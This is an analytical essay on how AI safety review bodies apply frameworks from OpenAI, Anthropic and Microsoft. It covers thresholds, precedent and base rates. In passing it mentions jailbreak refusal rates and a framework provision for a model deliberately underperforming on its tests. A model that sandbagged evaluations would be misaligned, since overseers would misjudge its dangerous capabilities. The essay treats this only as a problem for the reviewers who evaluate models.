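OpenAI's published thresholds come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. Most of the document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 without giving a release date. The company has described new practices since then, but version 2 still appeared to be the latest published version in November 2026.

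Each threshold in OpenAI's framework combines something reviewers can check with something they have to judge.

| Threshold | What reviewers can check | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Whether novices with the model do better than novices with the tools of 2021 | Whether the help is "meaningful" |
| Cybersecurity, High | Whether the model automated an attack from start to finish | Whether the target was "reasonably hardened" |
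| Cybersecurity, Critical | Whether the model found and exploited unknown flaws without human help | How many systems are "many", and which of them are "hardened" and "critical" |
| AI self-improvement, High | Very little directly | Whether the model's impact equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Whether progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | How much progress makes a "generational" improvement |

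If a model broke into one well-protected browser and one operating system, one panel might call that "many" systems and another might want ten. More testing would not resolve this, because the panels would agree on the facts. Specifying a number in the criterion would settle it, but any number would be somewhat arbitrary, since a model that broke into nine systems could be nearly as dangerous as one that broke into ten.

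OpenAI comes closest to a rule in its automated tests. It sets a score for each test in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. But a model that exceeds them has not necessarily crossed the actual capability threshold, because some tests can only help to rule a capability out, as OpenAI explains in its Frontier Governance Framework. Two panels could therefore follow the same text and reach opposite conclusions about a high-scoring model.

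The consequence of reaching the Critical level is worded as a rule. OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But version 2 describes safeguards for the High level only. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it had not done so when it named its first Critical model, so the people applying the halt also had to work out what would end it. Fortune (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development at that level. Whether a partial pause is enough depends on what "further development" covers and how much detail counts as having "specified" the safeguards.

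Even numerical thresholds can differ between a company's own documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An attack that could kill 200 people would count under the second document but not the first. A reviewer can apply either threshold consistently only after finding out which document governs the decision.

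OpenAI has since proposed that the industry base shared thresholds partly on a single measurement. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it, then over *N* tokens

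perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Two laboratories that tested the same model on the same text, divided into the same tokens, should get the same answer, so a threshold based on perplexity would produce very little noise. But perplexity is only loosely connected to any particular danger. A developer could train a model intensively on hacking and greatly increase the risk without much change in how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI wants companies to apply shared standards consistently, but accepts that interpreting them will take some judgment.

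### When are safeguards sufficient?

OpenAI makes "sufficiently minimize" easier to apply by breaking it into parts. Staff identify the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and match safeguards to each. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its efficacy and set a threshold. The advisory group considers the results along with the model's capability and the risks it creates. Panels that work through the same parts should decide more consistently than panels that only ask whether a model seems safe.

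But the framework contains no efficacy thresholds, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat its sample safeguards as a checklist. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking. Outsiders have no published criterion for deciding whether 80% would have been too low, or whether 91.5% is high enough when an attacker can try again.

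OpenAI's clause on other developers' releases also combines rules and standards. The company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment to its safeguards, and anyone can check whether it has. Judging whether the adjustment would "meaningfully" increase overall risk is much harder. Even if every condition holds, the clause permits an adjustment but doesn't require one, so one panel could relax the safeguards and another could keep them without either breaking the framework.

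Fortune (2025) read the clause as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised the conditions, including that the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. These readings are compatible, since the clause covers Critical models and the conditions limit it. How tightly they limit it depends on what reviewers count as a meaningful increase in risk.

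A competitor's release can also affect the decision without anyone invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from models that other companies have deployed. The framework does not require public acknowledgement of that step. If a similar model is already available, one panel might approve weaker safeguards than an earlier panel demanded. An outsider would then see two similar models treated differently for no stated reason. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring the group to record how much the baseline affected its advice.

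### From capability levels to written arguments

Anthropic began with a scheme that was closer to a rule. Version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and attached safeguards to them. Version 2, from 2024, still tied required safeguards to capabilities. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Deciding whether a model had that ability took judgment, but an outsider who knew the finding could predict the required safeguards.

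Anthropic relies much more on argument in version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. In its Risk Reports, the company argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. The policy also provides for external review, which the April revision strengthened.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage, but it wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations.

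Written arguments suit unforeseen cases because they can address a danger that nobody considered when the company defined its levels. They also give later reviewers more reasons to compare with the outcome. However, they make decisions harder to predict. A fixed level requires the company to add safeguards even if someone there has a clever argument against them. If the decision rests on a written report instead, that argument may be enough to avoid the safeguards, and a company with a release date has strong incentives to find it persuasive. External reviewers reduce this risk if they can examine the evidence themselves and record a view before they learn the company's conclusion. If they only comment on a finished report, they are likely to accept its choice of questions.

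### Vague terms and questions of fact

These problems extend beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%, and many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would decide. The scores measure how closely the documents follow good risk management, so a low one doesn't prove that a company decides inconsistently. Its staff may have detailed internal guidance. But outsiders can't hold a company to guidance they have never seen, or notice when new members of a review body depart from it.

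An older review system shows how an undefined term can affect review when cases are rare. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted the P3CO framework for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and cause serious disease in people. The framework required funding agencies to refer a proposal to a departmental panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, but it did not define that phrase.

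In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant and recommended that it develop a standard. The panel received very few projects, which could mean that very little research of this kind was going on or that the agencies read the phrase narrowly. Nobody can tell which from the panel's own files, because they don't include proposals that were never referred. An undefined term is therefore especially damaging when it determines which cases are referred for review. AI companies take the same risk when they ask whether a deployment has a "plausible" chance of reaching a threshold.

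A P3CO proposal that reached the panel had to satisfy eight criteria. Some were fairly concrete, such as whether the researchers had the capacity to do the work safely. Others called for more judgment, such as whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether the research was ethically justifiable. Suppose a second panel had a 95% chance of agreeing with the first on each criterion, independently of the rest. The two panels would agree on all eight only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. In practice the answers would be related, so the figure would probably be higher, but a long list of criteria doesn't guarantee consistency if each one leaves room for disagreement.

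Microsoft asks its product teams questions of fact and uses the answers to decide which requirements apply to each product. Under version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard (2022), disclosure requirements apply to systems that generate images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic. Teams are much more likely to agree on whether a product generates video than on whether it is "sensitive". This approach moves most of the judgment from hundreds of product teams to the few people who write the questions, who can correct a bad question for every team at once.

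Using factual questions to route products to review works best when products fall into familiar types. A team with something new could answer every question truthfully and still not be sent for review, because nobody had thought to ask about it. The team also has a reason to describe its product in whatever way brings the fewest requirements. A frontier developer could still use such questions as a minimum. It might refer any model for review that had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a test, that staff planned to give access to the training system, or that had been trained with much more computing power than the last reviewed model. A general question about unusual risks could catch some of the cases that the factual questions miss.

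### When the evidence is unresolved

Tests of a new model are often inconclusive, so written criteria can include a default for reviewers to follow when that happens. For dangerous capabilities, the cautious default is to treat the model as having reached the threshold unless the evidence rules that out.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy said that if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. OpenAI's commitment is weaker. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the company reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company followed the same practice when it tightened controls on Astra in August 2026. But version 2 of the Preparedness Framework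 doesn't explicitly require this practice, so a future panel could abandon it without breaking a written promise.

The justification is that the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Let *q* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, *M* the cost of missing it, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the threshold as reached has the lower expected cost when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, or

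*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous capability would be twenty times as bad as applying unnecessary safeguards, the company should apply the safeguards whenever *q*, the probability that the model has the capability, exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

A default can also reduce disagreement. Suppose five reviewers put the probability that a model has reached the threshold at 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. They split three to two on whether the model has more likely than not reached it, but they all agree that the probability is above 5%. Suppose their estimates for a weaker model are 1%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 12%. They would all agree under the "more likely than not" test, but they split under the cautious default. A default therefore changes which cases are borderline. This is still worthwhile if most of the important disagreements concern models in the middle of the range, or if a split over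 a weak model does less harm than a split over a strong one.

Reviewers may also interpret "rule out" differently. No test can reduce the probability that a model has the capability to zero, so a reviewer who takes the phrase literally would never approve anything without the stronger safeguards, while another might accept a single low score. A company can narrow this gap by specifying an acceptable probability or by listing in advance the test results that would count as ruling the capability out. If it does neither, reviewers must still use their own judgment to decide whether the criterion is met.

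OpenAI uses more specific defaults elsewhere. If a model may be deliberately underperforming in its tests, one option in the Preparedness Framework is to use a conservative upper bound on its ability. Other defaults require less caution. For instance, a model that OpenAI fine-tunes or otherwise derives from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

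OpenAI's monitoring system has the clearest default. When it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A company's deployment criteria could likewise state what teams must show, by when, and what happens if they fail, with deadlines in weeks instead of minutes. Missing evidence would then delay product teams, which would give them a reason to produce it.

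### Scoring each criterion before forming a view

Even with good criteria, reviewers may settle on an answer early and let it influence how they read the rest of the file. A reviewer impressed by a model's refusals might become less critical of its monitoring, a bias psychologists call the halo effect.

Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo designed the mediating assessments protocol to prevent this. As they describe it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), decision-makers first agree on a short list of assessments that the decision depends on. They then make each assessment on the facts, as independently of the others as possible. They discuss the decision as a whole only after completing every assessment. They don't have to follow the average score, so they can still use intuition at this final stage.

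For a model with strong hacking ability, a review body might assess how capable the model is without safeguards, how well it refuses harmful requests, how quickly monitors catch misuse, and how securely the company protects the model from theft. Different people could examine each question without seeing the others' scores. At the meeting, members would write down their own score for each question before anyone spoke. OpenAI already separates its report on capabilities from its report on safeguards, but its framework doesn't require members to score them independently.

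The benefit of independence can be calculated. Suppose a reviewer scores *k* criteria, each with an error variance of *v*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average error is

*v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If a reviewer averages scores on five criteria, each with error variance *v*, the average has an error variance of 0.2*v* when the errors are uncorrelated. If a strong first impression raises the correlation between the errors to 0.6, the variance is 0.68*v*, and the five scores together are little more informative than one.

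The protocol grew out of a method that Kahneman developed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which was almost useless for predicting performance. He had them score six traits one at a time, using factual questions, and the total predicted performance much better. To his surprise, an overall intuitive rating did about as well as the total, provided the interviewer gave it after scoring the traits. This is encouraging, but a company that makes one grave deployment decision a year can't check its scores as the army did, against the later performance of many recruits.

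Deployment review also differs from hiring because a single weakness can be decisive. If thieves can easily copy a model, its being excellent at refusing harmful requests doesn't compensate, since the thieves can remove that behavior. A review body should therefore set a minimum score for any criterion that others can't offset, before it sees the scores. Without a minimum, members may disagree about whether a low score was a reason to reject the deployment or just brought down the average.

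### Should consistency be the aim?

In *Should the Decisions of Institutional Review Boards Be Consistent?* (2019), the bioethicists Phoebe Friesen, Aimi Nadia Mohd Yusof and Mark Sheehan argue that research ethics boards should use discretion rather than a fixed procedure, with some safeguards to improve consistency. They compare the boards' work with criminal sentencing and describe a trade-off for anyone who regularly makes complex ethical decisions. Discretion makes decisions less consistent, but it lets people consider many morally relevant factors that a fixed procedure leaves out.

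Their argument has some force for AI. A rule that every model above a certain hacking score must stay inside the company would treat a release to a handful of hospital security teams the same as a release to the public. The people who wrote the rule may not have thought of the hospitals. An exception would help with that case, but there will always be another factor that no one has listed.

One reply is that discretion allows reviewers to respond to relevant factors but doesn't ensure that they do. The three committees that refused the WHEAT trial read the same protocol as the nine that approved it. They may have weighed real moral considerations differently, but for the researchers, the result depended on which committee they happened to get. Local review boards can sometimes defend such differences because they may serve different communities, but a company with a single review body and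 customers around the world can't easily do so.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw a different lesson from sentencing in *Noise*. They cite research showing that differences between American federal judges grew after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the national sentencing guidelines advisory. They accept that strict rules can be crude and that the drawbacks of reducing noise can outweigh the benefits. But they argue that, in that case, an organisation should look for a better way to reduce noise before deciding to tolerate it.

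A review body can also combine written criteria with discretion. The mediating assessments protocol leaves the final decision to reviewers' judgment and can include any factor they think relevant, such as who the customers are. How much discretion is appropriate depends on the question. Whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws without help is a factual question, so if two panels answer it differently, neither is showing greater moral sensitivity. The objection is much stronger for questions of values, such as whether hospitals' need for a defensive tool justifies the remaining risk. On such a question, a company could let a panel depart from the written criteria as long as it records the factor that persuaded it. Leadership could then decide whether to add that factor to the criteria before the next case arrives.

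## What can an earlier decision settle about a new case?

When written criteria leave room for judgment, reviewers can look at the body's earlier decisions. Suppose an AI company once released a model with strong hacking ability to a small group of vetted customers. When a similar model comes up for review, the earlier approval might require the panel to approve again, or it might only be a factor to consider. Unless the company decides which, two panels can give the same precedent different weight and reach opposite decisions.

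### How much weight should a precedent have?

A precedent is *binding* if reviewers must follow it whenever the new case is the same in the relevant respects, even if they think the earlier panel was wrong. It creates a *presumption* if they must follow it unless they can give a good reason not to. Otherwise it is only *information*, which they may find useful but can ignore without explanation.

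An earlier decision can carry three kinds of weight in American law. As Coleman explained in *Rationalizing Risk Assessment in Human Subject Research* (2003), a higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, while federal district judges treat one another's decisions as only persuasive. A federal agency that departs from its own earlier decisions in similar circumstances has to explain why.

Coleman, a law professor, wanted research ethics boards to borrow these practices. If an appeals body existed, its decisions would bind the boards. Decisions by one board would not bind others of equal rank, because binding them would give priority to whichever board happened to face an issue first. A board could depart from its own earlier decisions if it said so and gave its reasons.

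This kind of presumption probably suits most AI review bodies too. If a body has decided only one high-stakes case, making that decision binding would let a single panel control every similar case that followed. But if later panels could treat the decision as just information, the next one could reverse it without anyone noticing.

In debates about AI oversight, "binding" can also describe a decision that a company must follow. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) use the word this way in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, where they urge AI companies to set up independent bodies and to distinguish binding decisions from advisory recommendations. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which has issued more than 200 decisions about content on Meta's platforms. A ruling can bind Meta in this sense without obliging the board to decide the next case the same way, although they do argue that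 publishing decisions creates precedent.

### When is a new case the same as an old one?

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond distinguishes precedent from analogy in *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A court follows a precedent because the earlier case is the same as the new one, and it follows an analogy because the cases are similar. No two deployments match in every detail, so a review body that wants to rely on precedent needs a test for when two deployments count as the same.

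The philosopher John Horty developed a model of precedent for the common law, in which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them free to deal with new situations (Horty 2025). Under his *result model*, a body that approved a weaker case should also approve a stronger one.

The model treats a case as a list of factors, each of which counts for or against approval. Let *F₁* and *A₁* be the favourable and adverse factors in a case that the body approved, and *F₂* and *A₂* those in the new case. Under the condition that *When Precedents Clash* (2024) takes from Horty, the approval binds the new case if

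*F₁* ⊆ *F₂* and *A₂* ⊆ *A₁*

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every favourable factor that the old one had, and no adverse factor that the old one lacked.

Suppose a review body considers eight yes-or-no factors.

| Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|
| The company monitors use as it happens | The model has strong hacking ability |
| Only vetted customers get access | The model can reach the internet |
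| Outside experts have tested the safeguards | The model acts without approval for each step |
| The company can cut off access at once | The model can read confidential data |

Eight such factors make 2⁸ = 256 possible cases. The body has approved one, a model with monitoring, vetted customers and strong hacking ability, but none of the other five factors. The approval binds a new case only if that case also has monitoring and vetted customers, and has no internet access, unsupervised action or confidential data. The other three factors can be present or absent, because outside testing, a quick cut-off or weaker hacking ability would only strengthen the case for approval. The approval therefore binds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases, about 3% of the 256, including an exact repeat of the original.

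| New proposal | Does the earlier approval bind it? |
|---|---|
| Same factors, plus outside testing | Yes |
| Same factors, but without strong hacking ability | Yes |
| Same factors, plus internet access | No, because it adds an adverse factor |
| Same factors, but open to the public | No, because it lacks a favourable factor |
| Same factors, plus internet access, outside testing and a quick cut-off | No, because it still adds an adverse factor |

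Where the earlier approval does not bind, the body can either approve or refuse the new case. Internet access matters because nobody has yet decided whether monitoring and vetting are enough for a skilled hacking model that can reach outside systems. Outside testing and a quick cut-off might make up for the added danger, but the body would still have to judge whether they do.

Lawyers *distinguish* a precedent by pointing out relevant differences between it and the new case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how this works in CATO, a computer model of legal reasoning. After one side cites a precedent, its opponent points to a factor that helped that side's position in the precedent but is missing from the new case, or to a factor that hurts it and appears only in the new case. The first side can reply that another factor makes up for the missing one or cancels the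 added one. A court has opposing parties to make these arguments, but an AI review body may hear mainly from the team that wants approval, so it would do well to ask one reviewer to look for differences.

If the body refuses the model with internet access, the refusal also becomes a precedent. It binds any case with strong hacking ability, internet access, and no favourable factor other than monitoring and vetting. Sixteen cases fit this description, so the approval and the refusal together settle 24 of the 256 cases, or about 9%. Later panels can also see from the two decisions that internet access made the difference.

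A body with few cases can use the same condition to check its record exactly. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) calls a set of decided cases consistent if none of them violates the condition. A reviewer can compare each refusal with each approval and look for a refused case that was at least as strong as an approved one. Ten past decisions require at most 25 comparisons, few enough to do by hand. Precedents can also conflict, requiring opposite answers to the same new case. *A Modal Logic* resolves these conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. A company would need a similar rule, for example that a board decision outranks an advisory group's.

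Yes-or-no factors hide differences of degree. A model that can exploit one outdated browser and a model that can break into a bank might both count as having strong hacking ability. A review body can reduce this problem by dividing the factor into levels and treating a higher level as an additional adverse factor. The body must still notice a new kind of danger before it can add it to the list.

### How the stated reasons change a precedent's reach

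The count of eight is based on the assumption that both favourable factors mattered. In Horty's *reason model*, a panel says which favourable factors justified its decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the panel's reason includes every favourable factor present.

If the panel had written that monitoring alone justified the approval, the approval would apply to later cases even without vetted customers, so it would bind 16 cases instead of 8. It would bind many more if the body followed the strict model described in *A Modal Logic*, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies, without exception.

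| | Reason: monitoring and vetting | Reason: monitoring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Later panels can distinguish a case that adds an adverse factor | 8 cases | 16 cases |
| The reason applies without exception | 64 cases | 128 cases |

The same approval could therefore settle 3% of possible cases or half of them, depending on a sentence in the file and on whether later panels may distinguish it. The strict reading could oblige a panel to release an unsupervised model with internet access and confidential data because an earlier panel had been satisfied with the monitoring of a much less risky one. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues against thinking of courts as creating and modifying rules. An AI review body has its own reason to be wary of that view, since its first panel can't foresee what later models will do. It is safest for a panel to name the factors it relied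 on without claiming that fewer would have been enough.

### How Microsoft uses past cases

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews proposals that could affect people's life opportunities, safety or human rights, has many precedents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026.

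Nearly 30% of the year's cases were custom systems for particular customers, and nearly 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences. That is very roughly 28 cases, enough for a reviewer to find reasonable comparisons.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, describes how reviewers use earlier cases. After an employee reports a proposal, a Responsible AI Champ, who helps colleagues apply the company's policies, gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI. The Champ also checks past cases for existing guidance on a similar one. If there is none, or if the proposal needs more expertise, the Champ escalates it.

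Judging an old case similar enough is therefore an important decision in itself. An unnecessary escalation takes some of the experts' time, but if the Champ overlooks an adverse factor that the old case lacked, the experts may never see the new one. A company that works this way should have someone check a sample of the cases that Champs did not escalate.

The page illustrates the process with a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities during traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around. An expert group reviewed all three and decided that Microsoft would not support the use in traffic stops, which the customer then dropped. Microsoft agreed to support a proof of concept inside the prisons, on condition that people kept appropriate control over the system, staff received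 training, and the customer and the company exchanged feedback. The customer also had to come back to Microsoft about any deployment beyond those uses.

A patrol officer meets strangers in uncontrolled conditions, where a mistaken match can lead to a wrongful arrest, according to the page. A prison already has records of the people it holds. If this difference was what mattered, a later request to identify people at a protest would be much closer to the patrol case than to the prison case, even if the software were identical.

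The reason for the refusal also affects how long it should last. The group called the patrol use premature because neither the technology nor its surroundings were mature enough to limit the harm from errors. If both improved, a later panel could reconsider without contradicting the earlier decision. If the group had said law enforcement should never use facial recognition, better accuracy would have been irrelevant, and Microsoft could not consistently have supported the prison project.

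Microsoft's committees have changed since then. On the training page, hard cases went to the Sensitive Uses Working Group of Aether, an internal advisory committee, and could be escalated to Aether itself. The senior leadership team made the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team advises on such cases, with help from specialists on a Sensitive Uses Panel. Aether is one of several groups in the wider responsible AI community, and a Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer, provides executive oversight.

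The newer team also uses cases to write guidance before the company has a formal policy. In 2024 it drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents. This is sensible where enough cases exist, since a Champ can probably apply a page of guidance more reliably than many old decisions. A body with one or two grave cases has much less to generalise from.

### The argument for comparing cases

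Coleman thought that American ethics boards decided too much like juries. A jury in a negligence case judges a unique series of past events and doesn't have to explain its verdict. An ethics board approves plans for future behaviour, and many of those plans involve similar risks, so it can develop principles that apply across them. AI deployment review resembles the ethics board in this respect.

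He recommended that boards reason by analogy, which means finding earlier cases with relevant features in common and asking whether the differences justify a different result. For example, a board might allow a trial to give some patients a placebo for mild allergies although an effective treatment exists, because people may reasonably leave mild allergies untreated. It might reject a similar trial for pain during chemotherapy. By comparing the two, the board could learn that the suffering caused by going without treatment matters, without first settling on a general theory of placebos.

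Coleman expected earlier decisions to help reviewers in several ways. A reviewer who wants a different outcome from last time has to justify it. Members who hesitate to challenge a senior colleague can cite an earlier decision in support. Reviewers can also test a proposed reason by asking whether it would give an acceptable answer in the earlier cases, and they can learn which safeguards other boards required. For example, in one study that took people with schizophrenia off their medication, one patient died by suicide and another set out to assassinate the president. Some boards then required similar studies to keep patients in hospital.

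His argument rests on how courts work and on research into human judgment, not on an experiment showing that boards agree more often when they compare cases. He also acknowledged that analogy leaves plenty of discretion. Reviewers choose which cases to compare, what lesson to draw and how to apply it. Superficial similarities may mislead them, as when two lawsuits seem alike just because both involve car accidents. Two AI models from the same product line could likewise seem alike even if only one of them can act on a customer's accounts.

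The legal scholar Scott Brewer doubted that analogy works for open-ended judgments, such as whether a risk is reasonable, because such judgments don't produce clear rules. Coleman replied that earlier cases can still suggest how much weight to give a consideration. This is probably true of AI cases too, though mostly for recurring questions such as how closely to monitor an agent. A company may have no closely comparable earlier case for a model at a new capability level.

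### When the first decision is weak

Precedent can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a company will face ten identical cases, approval is the right answer, and a quarter of competent panels would wrongly refuse. If a different panel decides each case independently, the company can expect 2.5 wrong refusals, and there is almost no chance that all ten will be wrong. If the first decision binds the rest, the expected number is still 2.5, but bias replaces noise, because there is now a 25% chance that all ten cases will be wrongly refused.

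Extra care with the first case can reduce the danger. If three panels considered it independently and the company followed the majority, the chance of a wrong refusal would fall from 25% to about 16%, and every later case would benefit. Coleman suggested that boards might take more care anyway if they knew their decisions would bind them.

In Horty's result model, the weaker the case a body approves, the more later cases it must also approve. Approving a case with all four favourable factors and no adverse ones binds the body only when a case with exactly the same factors arises. But if it approves a case with one favourable factor and all four adverse ones, it must then approve every case with that favourable factor, which is half of the 256 possible cases.

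The legal theorist Larry Alexander called this general problem "bad beginnings" and concluded that reasoning by analogy is either impossible or perverse. Coleman thought the danger was smaller when earlier decisions don't bind, and that reviewers who compare old cases with new ones may discover the old mistakes. They are less likely to discover a wrong approval, though, because nobody has much reason to complain about it, while a product team will contest a refusal, just as a researcher would. Coleman therefore wanted any appeals system for ethics boards to cover approvals too, such as those with a certain number of dissenting votes. An AI company could similarly send split approvals to its board.

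### When each approval loosens the next

A series of decisions that each look reasonable can lead to an outcome no panel would have approved in one step. Approving the earlier example, a model with monitoring, vetted customers and strong hacking ability, leaves the body free to approve the same model with internet access, then to let it act unsupervised, and then to give it confidential data. Each new decision adds one adverse factor and contradicts no precedent. The first approval binds 8 cases, and the next three raise the total to 16, 32 and 64. By then, any model with monitoring and vetted customers must be approved, whatever adverse factors it has.

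The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a pattern like this at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching Challenger in much colder weather than on any earlier flight. Managers approved the launch anyway, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. In Horty's model, the cold was an added adverse factor, so the earlier approvals could not settle the case. The safe returns were also weak evidence that the seals were safe.

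Software companies have good reasons to compare a new model with its predecessor. Microsoft assessed its image generator MAI-Image-2 partly against MAI-Image-1, found the risk low and consistent with the earlier model's, and kept the same basic safeguards. Staff also reviewed more than 2,000 generated images and added protections before offering the model to outside developers. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that its standards slipped, but a company that relied only on comparisons with the previous model could come to accept much more risk over time. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last one approved, the tenth successor could be 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as risky as the original.

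Reviewers can remedy this by comparing each proposal with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest approval. If the company required a full review whenever risk exceeded the original level by 25%, the third successive 10% increase would trigger one, because it would bring the total increase to about 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). When nobody can quantify the risk, reviewers can list every adverse factor added since the last full review and consider them together.

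### Keeping precedents open to correction

Written reasons are the most basic protection. When Coleman wrote, American ethics boards had to record their reasons for rejecting a study or demanding changes, but generally not for approving one. He thought this odd, since only an approved study can harm anyone. AI review bodies should be especially careful to explain approvals, because those are the decisions later teams will cite. A useful explanation lists the adverse factors the panel accepted and the favourable ones it thought outweighed them.

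An approval can also carry an expiry date, after which it no longer counts as a precedent unless a panel renews it. For AI, it may be better for an approval to lapse when the facts change, such as when the model gains a new tool, someone defeats one of its safeguards, or the company extends it to a new group of users. OpenAI has already committed to recording foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold, and a company could use those conditions as the precedent's expiry terms. Expiry creates work, and busy reviewers may renew old approvals automatically, so the renewing panel should have to say what it checked.

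A panel that concludes an earlier decision was wrong should overrule it openly instead of inventing a trivial difference between the cases. The panel can fairly test a claimed difference by asking whether it would rely on that difference again if it supported the opposite outcome. Robert Klitzman has proposed that ethics boards publish their decisions as a kind of case law. In *Ethics Outside the Box*, Murphy responds to the worry that precedent would make boards inflexible by arguing that a board can explain any defensible departure from it.

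When a review body overrules an earlier AI approval, the system may still be running, and other teams may have released products that relied on the same precedent. Courts often don't face this problem when they overrule an old judgment. The body should identify those deployments and review them again. Otherwise two identical systems could operate under different conditions just because the body reviewed one of them before changing its mind.

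## Which earlier cases are comparable, and what can a handful of them show?

Earlier cases serve as precedents, and they can also be evidence of what will happen if reviewers approve a new one. If 4 of the last 80 similar releases led to a serious incident, a reviewer might start from a risk of 5% and adjust it for the details of the case. The 5% is a base rate, and the 80 releases are its reference class. The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to decide which releases count as similar.

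### One deployment, many classes

Imagine that a company wants to release an agent with strong hacking ability to a small group of vetted customers. Its reviewers want to know the chance of a serious incident within a year, and they find these records (the numbers are invented):

| Reference class | Releases | Serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own earlier agents | 6 | 0 | 0% |
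| AI systems that any company released only to vetted customers | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Agents that any company released | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Agents with strong hacking ability | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The new agent fits all four descriptions, and each rate is correct for its own class, so the reviewers could start from 0% or 25%.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty in 1949. It is known as the reference class problem, and he advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That would favour the four hacking agents over the 80 agents if four cases were enough for reliable statistics. But it doesn't help the reviewers choose between the hacking agents and the vetted releases, because neither class contains the other. They could combine the two descriptions, but perhaps no earlier release fits both. If they keep adding details, the class will eventually contain only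 the new agent, which has no record yet.

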